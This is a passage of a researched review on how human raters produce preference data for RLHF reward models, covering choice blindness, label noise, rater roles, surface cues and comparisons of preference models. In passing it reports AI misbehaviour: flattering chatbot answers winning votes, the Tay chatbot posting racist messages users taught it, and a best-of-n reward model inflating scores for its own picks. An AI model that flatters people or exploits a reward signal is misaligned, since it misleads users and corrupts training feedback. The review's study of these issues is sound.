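The simulations show that the choice of raters affects the verdicts, but they don't show that the excluded raters lacked preferences. Asking those raters to score the same requests again would be a fairer test of that. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would produce a better reward model.

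### Swapped choices

In a *choice blindness* experiment, the researcher secretly replaces a person's choice and checks whether they notice. The first experiments used photographs of faces, and people noticed only 13% of the swaps when they happened. Many then explained why they preferred a face they had rejected.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online workers each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers. The workers then had to justify some of their choices on a new page that showed only one answer, with the words "You selected this response as the better one." Four times per worker, the page showed the rejected answer. The workers noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%.

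In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. A worker chose the answer that explained the connection with the planet Venus. After the swap, the same worker praised the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, for its "specific and accurate information".

Wu concludes that the context of the question shapes the preferences that go into RLHF. The swaps are weak evidence for that, because they happened after the choice. A worker could have had a good reason for choosing an answer and then forgotten which of the two unfamiliar texts they had chosen. The page didn't show the other answer or indicate whether the worker had picked A or B, and some workers who suspected an error may not have bothered to object.

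The workers' explanations partly support this interpretation. Wu used language models to code the explanations, and they traced 34.5% to the answer the worker had originally chosen and 21% to the swapped one. Most of the rest were too vague to trace. So in about a third of cases, the worker apparently kept the original reasons but didn't report the swap. Wu's tests of AI judges also show that detection can depend heavily on having a record. DeepSeek-R1 accepted a false statement about its own choice 1.5% of the time when its earlier reasoning was in view, and 52% of the time when only the choice was.

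Better evidence for constructed preferences comes from earlier experiments that Wu cites, in which swaps affected what people did next. People led to believe they had chosen a face they had rejected were more likely to choose it later, and secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. Researchers could test this for chatbot answers by showing people the same pair again and seeing whether they choose the same answer, but Wu leaves this to future work.

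### How much bad data a reward model can hide

Wu also tested the effect of wrong preference labels by training reward models on a public Anthropic dataset with some of its labels reversed at random. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller of two reward models predicted the winner in test pairs only 0.9 percentage points less often. With 30% reversed, it did so 4.5 points less often. But the average gap between the scores of the better and worse answers shrank much faster. For the smaller model, it halved with 16% of the labels reversed, and for the larger one, with 33%.

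In the Boltzmann model, random label errors distort the difference in value between two answers more easily than they change which answer ranks higher. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B. If 30% of the labels are then reversed at random, A's share falls to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. A still wins, but the fitted difference in value falls from 1.39 to 0.49. A developer who checks only whether the reward model ranks the right answer higher would notice little wrong.

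Reversing half the labels leaves no information about preferences. Wu had reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers. When a model trained on the original labels scored the picks, those made by the model trained on half-reversed labels did no better than random ones. The scores that model gave its own picks still kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

These results show the effect of wrong labels, but not how common they are. The 91% of swaps that workers missed can't be used as an estimate, because an ordinary annotation platform records each choice before the rater could forget it. Reversing labels at random is also a poor imitation of constructed preferences, which should lean in a particular direction. Wu found that reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of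 it intact. This is worrying if raters are least reliable on close calls.

### Close calls and clear differences

Most evidence for unstable preferences comes from close calls. Lichtenstein and Slovic matched their bets in average value. In Bansal and colleagues' data, the two answers' ratings differed by an average of 1.58 points when both formats produced the same preference and 1.28 when they produced opposite ones. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. A rater who prefers a working program to one that crashes will presumably prefer it in any format.

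How reassuring this is depends on the pairs developers collect. Two answers by the same model to the same request are often similar in quality, and requests about politics or emotional support may have no clearly better answer. Ghafouri and colleagues expect non-attitudes and constructed preferences to be most common on such questions, where developers also rely most on human judgment.

### Is an unsteady preference still a preference?

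Defenders of the formal models can reply that the models allow people's answers to vary. In Thurstone's model, the impression an item makes changes from one look to the next. Economists call this a *random utility model*, and it can treat the influence of context as another source of variation. If a rater picks A over B in 75% of contexts, the rater has a weak preference for A, which the Boltzmann model represents as a difference in value of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues think this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences.

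By the same reasoning, some non-attitudes are fairly harmless. Suppose 60 of 100 raters have no preference and answer by coin toss, while the other 40 all prefer A. A wins about 70% of the votes, so the reward model gets the order right and only underestimates the difference. But if the 60 habitually pick the longer answer and B is longer, B wins 60 to 40, although no rater prefers its content.

Averaging removes the influence of context only if that influence varies between judgments and doesn't consistently favour one side. The format of a question usually stays the same throughout a dataset, so its influence may not average out. If Lichtenstein and Slovic's students had priced their bets a thousand times, the long shot would presumably still have been priced higher. A random utility model could fit either the students' prices or their choices well, but it would need different values for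 the same bets in each case. Collecting more answers of either kind would not settle which values a machine should use to bet on the students' behalf.

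## What question raters take themselves to be answering

Even a rater whose preferences never waver has to decide what "better" means. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether two cold remedies are safe to take together. The chatbot replies, in one curt sentence, that both contain paracetamol and that taking both risks an overdose. The reply is correct, but the developer's guidelines say that every answer about medicines should refer the user to a pharmacist, and this one doesn't. The same rater could honestly give it any of these scores out of 7:

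| The question, as the rater reads it | What decides the score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Do I like this reply? | The tone is brusque | 3 |
| Is it correct? | The facts are right | 7 |
| Would the designers want it? | It breaks the rule about pharmacists | 2 |
| Should the AI learn to answer like this? | People need the warning, but an AI that never refers anyone to a pharmacist will sometimes be wrong | 5 |

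The rater's values are the same in every row. Two raters who agree on all four points can still give scores that differ by five, and the developer will probably attribute the difference to taste or carelessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues would call the rater's reading of the question hidden context. This hidden context is partly a failure of measurement, which clearer instructions could fix, but someone first has to decide which question to ask.

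### Three jobs a rater might have

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the answer depends on why the developer consults raters, and distinguishes three roles.

- **Extension.** Raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case. They should answer as the designers would, and a designer who disagrees can simply overrule them.
- **Evidence.** Raters know something the designers don't. It may be a fact, as when a pharmacist checks medical advice, or it may be what a community thinks, as when ordinary users say whether a joke is offensive.
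- **Authority.** Raters' answers count because of who the raters are, as votes do, whether or not the answers are correct. Coyne doubts that a lone rater has this standing, but thinks a randomly chosen, representative group could have it if the developer agreed to defer to the group.

The raters' role determines how a developer should check the data. If raters are supposed to extend the designers' judgment, it makes sense to test them against the designers' own answers. If they are supposed to represent the public, dropping those who disagree with the designers defeats the purpose, and low agreement may just mean that the public is divided.

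OpenAI's researchers wrote that InstructGPT was aligned to their own preferences, and they selected contractors partly for agreeing with them. In a 2022 project, Anthropic's researchers let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit" and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne classes the OpenAI project as extension and the Anthropic one as evidence. But OpenAI's instructions also asked contractors to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whose idea of harm to use. Coyne expects such instructions to produce *fragmentation*, where some raters apply company policy, others their own judgment, and others what they take to be community standards. Coyne suggests this might partly explain why raters agree so little, and calls for experiments on how instructions affect them.

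Small changes in a question's wording can suggest different roles for the rater. "Which best fits company policy?" suggests extension, and "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" suggests evidence. Asking whether the system should be able to produce an output at all suggests authority. Simply asking raters which answer they prefer doesn't involve a question of fact, so Coyne thinks a representative group could answer with authority, though hired contractors are rarely representative.

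Coyne recommends having a different kind of rater judge each quality separately. For the cold remedies, people with medical knowledge would judge the warning, and people trained on the guidelines would judge the missing referral. Coyne acknowledges that this leaves open how much each judgment should count, but a single overall score also weights the qualities, without anyone choosing the weights.

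D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, describe RLHF as a mixture of survey research, because it collects and combines people's judgments, and content moderation, because it determines what the system may produce. They find that it falls short of established survey standards, including *construct validity* (whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure) and a clear definition of the population whose views the answers represent. Developers tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour, then filter out or merge their disagreements.

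A pollster who told respondents how to answer would learn little about public opinion, but a moderation team needs such instructions. The problem arises when a developer runs the process like moderation and describes the result as what people prefer. D'Alonzo and colleagues base their critique on OpenAI's public documents since 2017, which can show what the company disclosed but not how its raters understood the task.

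### Scores as lessons

Raters may also pick a score for its effect on the learner. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked people to train imaginary dogs to walk along a path into a house without entering the garden. In the first experiment, 39 people each watched 24 different dogs make one move each. They responded to each move on a slider that ran from an electric shock to treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

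Of the 39 people, 36 gave responses that would let a dog keep gaining reward by never going home. For example, if a step toward the house scores 0.5 and a step back scores −0.25, the dog gains 0.25 on every round trip, but stops gaining once it enters the house. Ho and colleagues had asked the participants which combinations of praise and scolding a dog would welcome, so they didn't have to guess how much praise makes up for a scolding. One six-step loop through the garden received an average total of 1.20, with each move scored from −1 to 1.

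Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise to tell the dog that a move was right, not as a reward for it to maximize. Fifteen people's responses closely matched this account. Another 16 people rewarded almost any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction, which neither theory predicted.

In a later experiment, 180 people trained simulated dogs that learned from their feedback. Some dogs tried to collect as much reward as possible, while others treated each response as a clue to which move the trainer considered correct. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but only the second kind consistently went into the house. When dogs exploited the rewards given along the path, their trainers did not reduce those rewards. The reward collectors could have learned the task, since simulated trainers who punished wrong moves and gave rewards only on arrival could teach every type of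 dog.

People praised a dog less as it improved. In a version where the dog performed perfectly for seven days, the loop no longer earned significantly more than zero, although people still praised correct steps.

These results are evidence against treating each score as the reward for a step and adding the scores up, as the partial return model would. An agent trained that way would behave like the circling dogs, or the van that earns money for every move and never arrives. Regret is closer to what the trainers seem to have meant, because it measures whether a move was right. But the trainers gave correct moves positive scores, so an algorithm based on regret would have to treat those scores as zero regret.

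Ho and colleagues point out that the distinction disappears when the learner only chooses one of several actions, because both theories then predict the same feedback. It therefore shouldn't matter for a chatbot that gives one answer and stops, but it could matter a great deal if people score the individual steps of an AI agent's work.

### Choosing on the AI's behalf

People will even give up money to teach an AI. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and a second accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing, so someone who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero.

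Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had 213 people accept or reject 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. They told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI that they would face in a later session. This group rejected offers of $1 to $3 more often than the 103 controls did (p = 0.01), but the groups treated offers of $4 to $6 alike. Whether an offer supposedly came from a person or an AI made no significant difference. Participants received only 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 could cost them at most 15 cents.

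The people training the AI might have rejected unfair offers to get better ones for themselves later. A second experiment made that unlikely, because participants also rejected unfair offers more often when only other people would face the AI. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same shift across five studies, and found that it persisted when people played again knowing that their choices would no longer train an AI.

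In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) changed the AI's role so that it would learn to respond to offers. A selfish trainer should now accept low offers, to collect the money and to teach the AI to accept low offers later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely more on intuition than on calculation when they train AI. The dog trainers similarly marked the right move without working out what the learner would do with the reward.

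A preference model that treats choices as reports of personal value would misread people who choose differently when an AI is learning from them. Suppose someone normally accepts a $3 offer 70% of the time, but only 50% of the time when an AI is learning. Under the Boltzmann model, the estimated value of accepting relative to rejecting falls from 0.85 to 0, although $3 is worth as much to that person as before.

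Treiman and colleagues describe the shift as a bias in the training data. That is right if the developer wants to predict how people behave when they aren't training an AI, but the choices people make while training one may be better data if the developer wants to know how an AI ought to behave. Professional raters usually know that they are training an AI, so their data contain no ordinary choices for comparison.

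Not everyone who trains an AI will want to teach it fairness. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), Treiman says that "other people might have different agendas." In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it within 16 hours because users had deliberately taught it to post racist and sexist messages.

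### Judging by what is easy to see

A rater may know which question to answer but be unable to answer it. Checking a legal argument can take an hour, while anyone can see at once that it is long, confident and neatly formatted. Raters may then judge quality by these visible features.

Supposed authorship can serve as such a cue. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They asked 556 people which of the two passages better matched the intended style, and randomly varied the labels:

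| Labels | People chose GPT-4's passage | AI judges chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The passages were the same in every condition, so the labels must have caused the shift. But for people, the human label also named a celebrated author. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with neutral labels and found a similar bias, but they tested only AI judges. The task also differs from ordinary rating, where both answers usually come from an AI and the rater knows it. The result may matter more for developers who replace human raters with AI judges, since the labels affected AI judges far more than they affected people.

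Length is a cue that nearly every rater can see. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), 94 people scored pairs of chatbot answers to 100 prompts, either by reading them or by listening to a synthetic voice. Both groups gave longer answers higher scores, but the effect was stronger among readers. The two groups' average scores favoured the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, barely better than chance. Many of the pairs were close, and the groups agreed more often on pairs with a clearer winner. Length may also be a fair sign of quality, because a longer answer often contains more.

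To find cues that nobody had thought to look for, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, analysed seven preference datasets. They trained a small neural network to pick out recurring differences between the two answers in a pair, and had a language model describe each difference in words. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant. Raters' preferences differed sharply between datasets:

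| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| Reddit | Is definitive and unqualified | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |

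Some of these differences seem to come from raters reading the question differently. An LMArena user whose request is refused will probably dislike the refusal, whereas Anthropic asked many of its raters to judge answers by how harmful they were. LMArena users often voted for toxic content over a refusal. When Movva and colleagues relabelled such examples, a reward model's score on a safety test improved by 37% with no loss in overall performance. The users had apparently voted for what they liked, which was not what a designer would want the AI to learn.

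But the datasets also contain different requests and answers. PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, gave raters the same instruction, yet the recurring differences between answers in PRISM were mostly in style and willingness to engage, while those in Community Alignment were mostly in content and values. The estimates are correlations, and Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming, so their results can't show whether raters would prefer neat formatting to a correct answer. Raters may also prefer a list because it is easier to use.

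The best evidence that raters look past such cues comes from Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (2026). Prolific supplies raters commercially, so it has an interest in showing that they judge well. In its study, 23,707 people in Britain and the United States talked to pairs of anonymous chatbots about whatever they liked, and cast 50,769 votes that picked a winner. For every win by a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering, there were 2.49 wins by a more effective answer that was neither. Longer answers did slightly worse overall.

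The ratio covers only the votes that fit one of those two descriptions. Prolific also reports that answers used to win on surface features in 6.6% of contests and now do so in nearly 9%, while the lead of effective answers shrank from about 10 percentage points to 6. If these figures count the same votes, the two kinds of win make up only about a quarter of all votes, and the recent ratio is closer to 1.7 to 1. A language model scored the answers for effectiveness and flattery, so "substance" here means substance as rated by another AI. Flattery still helped a little. When Prolific allowed for each chatbot's general strength, a standard increase in flattery multiplied the odds of winning by 1.12, compared with 1.28 for effectiveness.

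Prolific's participants brought their own problems to the chatbots and could often tell whether an answer helped. Broukhim and colleagues' participants judged answers to other people's questions, which may be why length impressed them more. The studies also used different chatbots, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people rely on visible cues when they can't judge quality directly.

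Prolific's data also complicate Coyne's proposal to collect a separate judgment of each quality. Participants chose an overall winner and also rated task performance, communication style, fluidity and trust. A single underlying factor accounted for 65% of the variation in their five answers, so most people seem to have formed one general impression and repeated it in each answer. They could sometimes separate the questions, since in about 17% of votes the overall winner lost on at least one of the four qualities. In the other cases, getting separate judgments may require asking different people about each quality.

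## Which model fits human preference data best

Every preference model gives a probability to each judgment a rater could make, so researchers can compare models by how much probability each one gave to the judgments raters actually made.

### Measuring fit

The usual measure of fit is the cross-entropy loss from the fitting step, averaged over judgments. $e^{-\text{loss}}$ converts this average into the typical probability the model assigned to the judgments people made. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to 50%, the same as guessing, and 0.36 to 70%.

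Accuracy is a simpler measure. It is the share of judgments in which the rater chose the item that the model favoured, regardless of how confident the model was. Suppose two models are both right 70% of the time, but one always gives its favoured item a probability of 70% and the other always gives it 99%. Their losses are 0.61 and 1.39, so the overconfident model has a higher loss than guessing would. Accuracy is useful to researchers who doubt the Boltzmann curve, because it depends only on which item the model scores higher. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report both measures for this reason.

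A model with more adjustable parameters can fit a set of judgments better just by adapting to chance patterns in the data. In ten-fold cross-validation, researchers split the judgments into ten parts, fit the model to nine and measure its loss on the tenth, repeating this until they have tested on every part. Extra flexibility then helps only if it captures a pattern that recurs. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) uses Bayes factors instead. These average the probability of the data over all the parameter values a model allows, so a model that could have fit almost any result gains little from fitting this one.

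How often people disagree limits how accurately any model can predict their choices. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which puts the highest possible accuracy somewhere between 73% and 84%. If each contractor picked the more popular answer 84% of the time on every pair, two contractors would agree on 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of pairs, and a model that always picked the more popular answer would be right 84% of the time. If the contractors were instead unanimous on 46% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, they would still agree 73% of the time, but no model could be right more often than that. OpenAI's reward models, at 72%, could therefore have been anywhere from 1 to 12 points below the ceiling, and only repeated judgments of the same pairs would show how far.

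### Fifty people and a delivery van

The most direct evidence on partial return and regret is the van experiment by Knox and colleagues. They recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $5 each. Participants learned the rules in dollars, then drove the van themselves on practice maps that each taught one or two rules. The map added a few rules to the simplified task: a move on brick cost $2, a coin gave back $1, a roadblock cost an extra $1, and hitting a sheep cost $50 and ended the trip. Training ended with two trips on the experiment's ten-by-ten map.

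Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips, answering "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. They also removed 58 people who did badly on a quiz about the rules, and another 35 who at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. This left 50 people and 1,812 judgments of 1,245 different pairs. Hitting a sheep is terrible under both models, so the screening probably made both look better than they would with ordinary raters.

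Knox and colleagues also deliberately picked many pairs on which the two models disagree, out of nearly 30 million possible pairs. With pairs drawn at random, the models would probably make more similar predictions and have closer scores.

The researchers first checked whether people considered anything beyond the money inside each clip. On a map without chance events, the difference in regret between two clips has two parts:

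$$\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1) = \Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} r_t - \sum_{\sigma_2} r_t\Big) + \big(\Delta V_1 - \Delta V_2\big)$$

Here $\Delta V$ is the value of a clip's end state minus the value of its start state, or how much the van's prospects improved. Knox and colleagues looked at all the pairs in which the first clip earned $1 less than the second. The partial return model predicts the same choice probability for all these pairs, so the van's prospects should make no difference. But the more the first clip improved the van's prospects compared with the second, the more often people chose it (rank correlation of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001). The same was true when the first clip earned $2 less. The other groups had too few informative pairs to test.

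The researchers then compared the models by ten-fold cross-validation. Because they knew the true rewards, they had to fit only one number, the reward scale, for each of the two main models. They also tried a model with three free weights, for the start value, the money and the end value.

| Model | Average loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
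| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Three free weights | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret fits a single judgment only slightly better than partial return does, but over 1,812 judgments, a difference of 0.047 per judgment makes the whole set of answers about $10^{37}$ times as probable under regret. That figure overstates the evidence because answers from the same person aren't independent, but the overstatement would have to be very large to reverse the result. Even so, neither model is much use for predicting a particular person's next choice.

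Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable because Knox and colleagues counted "same" as half a vote for each clip. The best possible prediction for a tie is therefore 50%, which gives a loss of 0.69. If a fifth of the answers were ties, even a perfect model would have an average loss of 0.14. The researchers don't report the share of ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) avoids the problem by giving ties their own probability, so correctly predicting a tie can lower a model's loss.

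Disagreement between people further raises the lowest loss a model can achieve. If people split 80 to 20 on every pair, a model that predicted the exact split would still have a loss of 0.50, not far below the regret model's 0.57. The data contain only about 1.5 judgments per pair, too few to show how evenly people were split. Careless clicking is a less likely explanation for the remaining loss. Knox and colleagues added a constant chance of a random answer to each model, as Christiano and colleagues had done, and no model's loss improved.

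The three fitted weights suggest that regret goes wrong by subtracting the full start value. If we scale the weight on money to 1, the weights on the start value, the money and the end value are 0, 1 and 0 for partial return, −1, 1 and 1 for regret, and 0, 1 and 1 for the bootstrapped return with accurate forecasts. The fitted weights were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People apparently counted what the van could still earn almost as fully as the money in the clip, but subtracted only about half of what it could have earned from the start, which is midway between regret and the bootstrapped return. This could mean that each rater gives a van some credit for starting near its destination, or that half the raters subtract the start value and the other half ignore it.

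The experiment's main limitation is that people had learned the reward function beforehand. When the rewards are unknown, a flexible reward model can make a wrong preference model hard to detect. People may also judge conversations differently from moves on a grid. Since the map had no chance events, regret and change in expected return made identical predictions, so the results support both equally. Their predictions differed on the later map with tunnels, but the two models matched almost the same share of choices.

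### Moments that count more than others

A rater may remember a clip for one near-collision and hardly notice the rest. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, allow for this by giving each step a weight $w_t$:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} w_t r_t - \sum_{\sigma_2} w_t r_t\Big)$$

The weights depend on the whole clip, and the reward for a step can depend on everything in the clip up to that point. Suppose a clip has four steps worth 1, 1, 1 and −2. With equal weights of 0.25, it scores 0.25, and a rater would tend to prefer it to a clip in which nothing happens. If the bad step has a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the clip scores −1.1, and the rater would tend to prefer the clip in which nothing happens.

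A neural network learned both the weights and the rewards from people's choices. In clips of a four-legged robot in a maze, the weights rose sharply when the robot turned toward the goal or flipped over. Robots trained on the learned rewards scored 49 on average in the maze tasks, compared with 20 for those trained with the usual equal-weight model and 59 for those trained on the benchmark's own reward. The advantage over the equal-weight model was much smaller when a robot arm handled objects, with success rates of 75% for the learned weights and 73% for equal weights.

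This is weaker evidence about raters than the van experiment. The researchers provided the judgments themselves, and their main tests measured how well the trained robots performed, not how well the model predicted new judgments. The method also did well when a program produced the judgments by adding up the benchmark's rewards. That program weighted every moment equally, so the method can't have succeeded there by matching a rater's uneven weights. With human judgments too, part of its advantage may come from learning more efficiently.

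The sharp rises in weight could also reflect raters' concern for what the robot can still achieve. Turning toward the goal or falling on its back changes those prospects, so raters who care about them would react to the same moments. Distinguishing the two explanations would require fitting Kim and colleagues' model and a regret model to the same judgments, then comparing them on new ones. Kim and colleagues suggest combining the two.

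### Testing for a single order of preference

Researchers can test whether a rater's choices come from fixed values plus noise even if they don't know the values. If a rater picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the Boltzmann model predicts that the rater will pick A over C 78% of the time. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires only that this figure be at least 70%, the larger of the other two. Any model that gives each item a fixed value and independent noise from the same distribution meets this condition. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires only that the figure be at least 50%. A figure of 65% would violate strong transitivity and so rule out both the Boltzmann model and Thurstone's simplest case, but the order A, B, C could still be right because weak transitivity would hold.

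Choices can violate even the weak condition without any circular preferences behind them. Suppose a rater's ranking changes with their mood, and is equally often A, B, C, or B, C, A, or C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time, although none of the rankings is circular. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of those three preferences, so in any mixture of rankings their probabilities can't add up to more than 2. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* tests language models against both the weak condition and the mixture model.

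Language models are convenient subjects because researchers can repeat a question as often as they like. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found violations of strong stochastic transitivity in every combination of model and dataset it tested. The violations were too large to come from independent noise around any single preference order.

Counting cycles in single judgments is less informative. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had language models compare long answers to questions, and reported transitivity violations in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. But a Boltzmann rater who compared each pair of three equally good answers once would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, so some of these cycles may be noise. More cycles also don't always mean worse judgment. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*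 (2025) found that letting AI judges reason before comparing two answers made them more accurate but less transitive.

These results matter for developers who train on AI judgments. They provide little evidence about people, and the evidence that individual people have intransitive preferences is disputed. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way such preferences could arise. A rater might judge robots on position, speed and stability, and prefer whichever robot is better on two of the three. If the robots rank A, B, C on position, B, C, A on speed and C, A, B on stability, the rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Three people who each cared only about a different one of these qualities would produce the same cycle by majority vote.

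### Why single chatbot answers can't decide

Most human preference data for language models are choices between two answers to the same request. If the exchange ends after the answer, partial return and regret predict the same choices, so their losses are equal on any such dataset.

If raters judge one answer at a time, the learned score can represent the quantity in either model, so even data from continuing conversations don't help decide between them. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* argues for regret, claiming that people compare an answer with a better one they imagine. That may be true, but a better fit to judgments of single answers can't confirm it.

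Judgments of whole stretches of conversation could help distinguish the models. As far as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues know, developers have not yet widely used such judgments in training.

### What fitting recovers when the Boltzmann model is false

An algorithm will fit the Boltzmann model to any set of choices, even ones that don't follow it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, with unlimited data, the fitted model is the Boltzmann model closest to the true choice probabilities. The closest model has the smallest average *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which is the extra loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. The average gives more weight to pairs that raters compared more often.

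The choice of pairs can therefore determine which answer ranks first. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. If the developer collects all three comparisons equally often, the fitted values are equal. If the developer collects only A against B and B against C, the model ranks A first and C last, and predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, although raters prefer C to A 70% of the time. If the developer collects only B against C and C against A, the model ranks B first and A last.

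Held-out judgments won't reveal the error if they cover the same pairs as the training data. In the example with two comparisons, the model fits both perfectly, and more judgments of those pairs would only confirm that fit. A fair test has to include pairs that the model did not see in training.

A good fit can also come from how the developer built the dataset. Pukdee and colleagues proved that if the winning and losing answers to a request are independent draws from two separate sources, the Boltzmann model describes the resulting data exactly. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the winning source and its probability under the losing source. A developer can create such data by generating "good" answers with one model and "bad" answers with another. An answer that the good source writes 30% of the time and the bad source 10% of the time gets a score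 of ln 3, or about 1.1, even if no one has judged it.

### Separating values from biases

Even a model that perfectly fit a rater's choices on every possible pair of outputs would not establish what the rater wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) treats behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward function and a *planner*. The planner is the rule by which a person gets from rewards to actions, including all their biases.

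Suppose a rater always picks the longer answer. The rater may value length and choose well, value brevity and always choose the wrong answer, value neither and follow a habit, or value accuracy and mistake length for a sign of it. All four explanations fit the choices perfectly, and more choices of the same kind won't show which one is right. But the chatbot that would suit the rater is very different under each explanation.

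Armstrong and Mindermann proved that we can't settle the matter by preferring the simplest explanation, because some absurd explanations are almost as simple as any explanation can be. Once we have a description of what a person does, it takes only a few more words to say that they want to do exactly that, or that they want the opposite and always fail. A true account would have to describe human values and human biases separately, so it is probably longer.

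One reply is that modest assumptions remove most of the absurdity. If we assume that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, we can rule out the rater who values brevity and always fails. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that assumptions can solve the problem, but point out that they cannot come from the behaviour itself. This assumption also leaves the hardest case open, because a rater who values length and one who mistakes it for accuracy may both usually get what they want.

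Researchers can also fix people's values and measure how people turn those values into choices. Knox and colleagues taught people the van's rewards, so the researchers could attribute any consistent departure from those rewards to the planner. We can apply such a measurement to chatbot ratings only if we assume that people have the same biases in both tasks.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, take a similar approach to behaviour that is consistently imperfect. In their example, a person has walked to work by route A for four days, although route B is shorter. The usual Boltzmann model treats each day's detour as an independent mistake and still predicts B on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan's model instead gives each whole policy a probability that rises with its expected reward, and updates these probabilities as it observes the person. It soon predicts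 route A.

In the cooking game Overcooked, this method predicted players about as well as a model trained on far more human data. In some settings, the usual Boltzmann model was no better than a random baseline. But Laidlaw and Dragan knew the reward in their tests. An observer who doesn't know the reward can't rule out that the person on route A enjoys the view.

We could also ask raters about their choices. If a rater prefers the longer answer but changes their mind on learning that half of it is repetition, they probably didn't value length for its own sake. This inference assumes that second thoughts reveal a person's values better than first ones, which is reasonable but can't be established from clicks alone, however many we collect.

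### An experiment with all the accounts in it

The van task could test the formal models and the psychological accounts on the same judgments. People would learn the rewards in dollars and see the odds for each tunnel on the screen. They would rate some clips from 1 to 7 and compare others side by side. The experimenter would randomly vary whether a van came out of a tunnel safely or hit the sheep, and whether the other clips in the batch were mostly good or mostly bad. Repeating some of the questions a week later would show how consistent people's answers are, which limits how well any model could predict them.

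| Account | Safe exit instead of the sheep | Better clips in the rest of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Score rises with the money in the clip | No change |
| Regret | No change | No change |
| Change in expected return | Score rises by the full difference in luck | No change |
| Outcome bias | Score rises by part of that difference | No change |
| Range-frequency theory | No prediction of its own | Rating falls, but side-by-side choices stay the same |

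Range-frequency theory describes how impressions become ratings, so it can be combined with any of the other accounts. A model could set the impression to $-\text{regret} + k \times \text{luck}$ and then convert it to a rating with the range-frequency formula. $k$ is the share of luck that people count, and a value between 0 and 1 would indicate outcome bias. The experimenter would fit $k$ and the weight on range to some participants' ratings and test the predictions on the rest. Pairs with equal money but different prospects would show whether partial return fits better.

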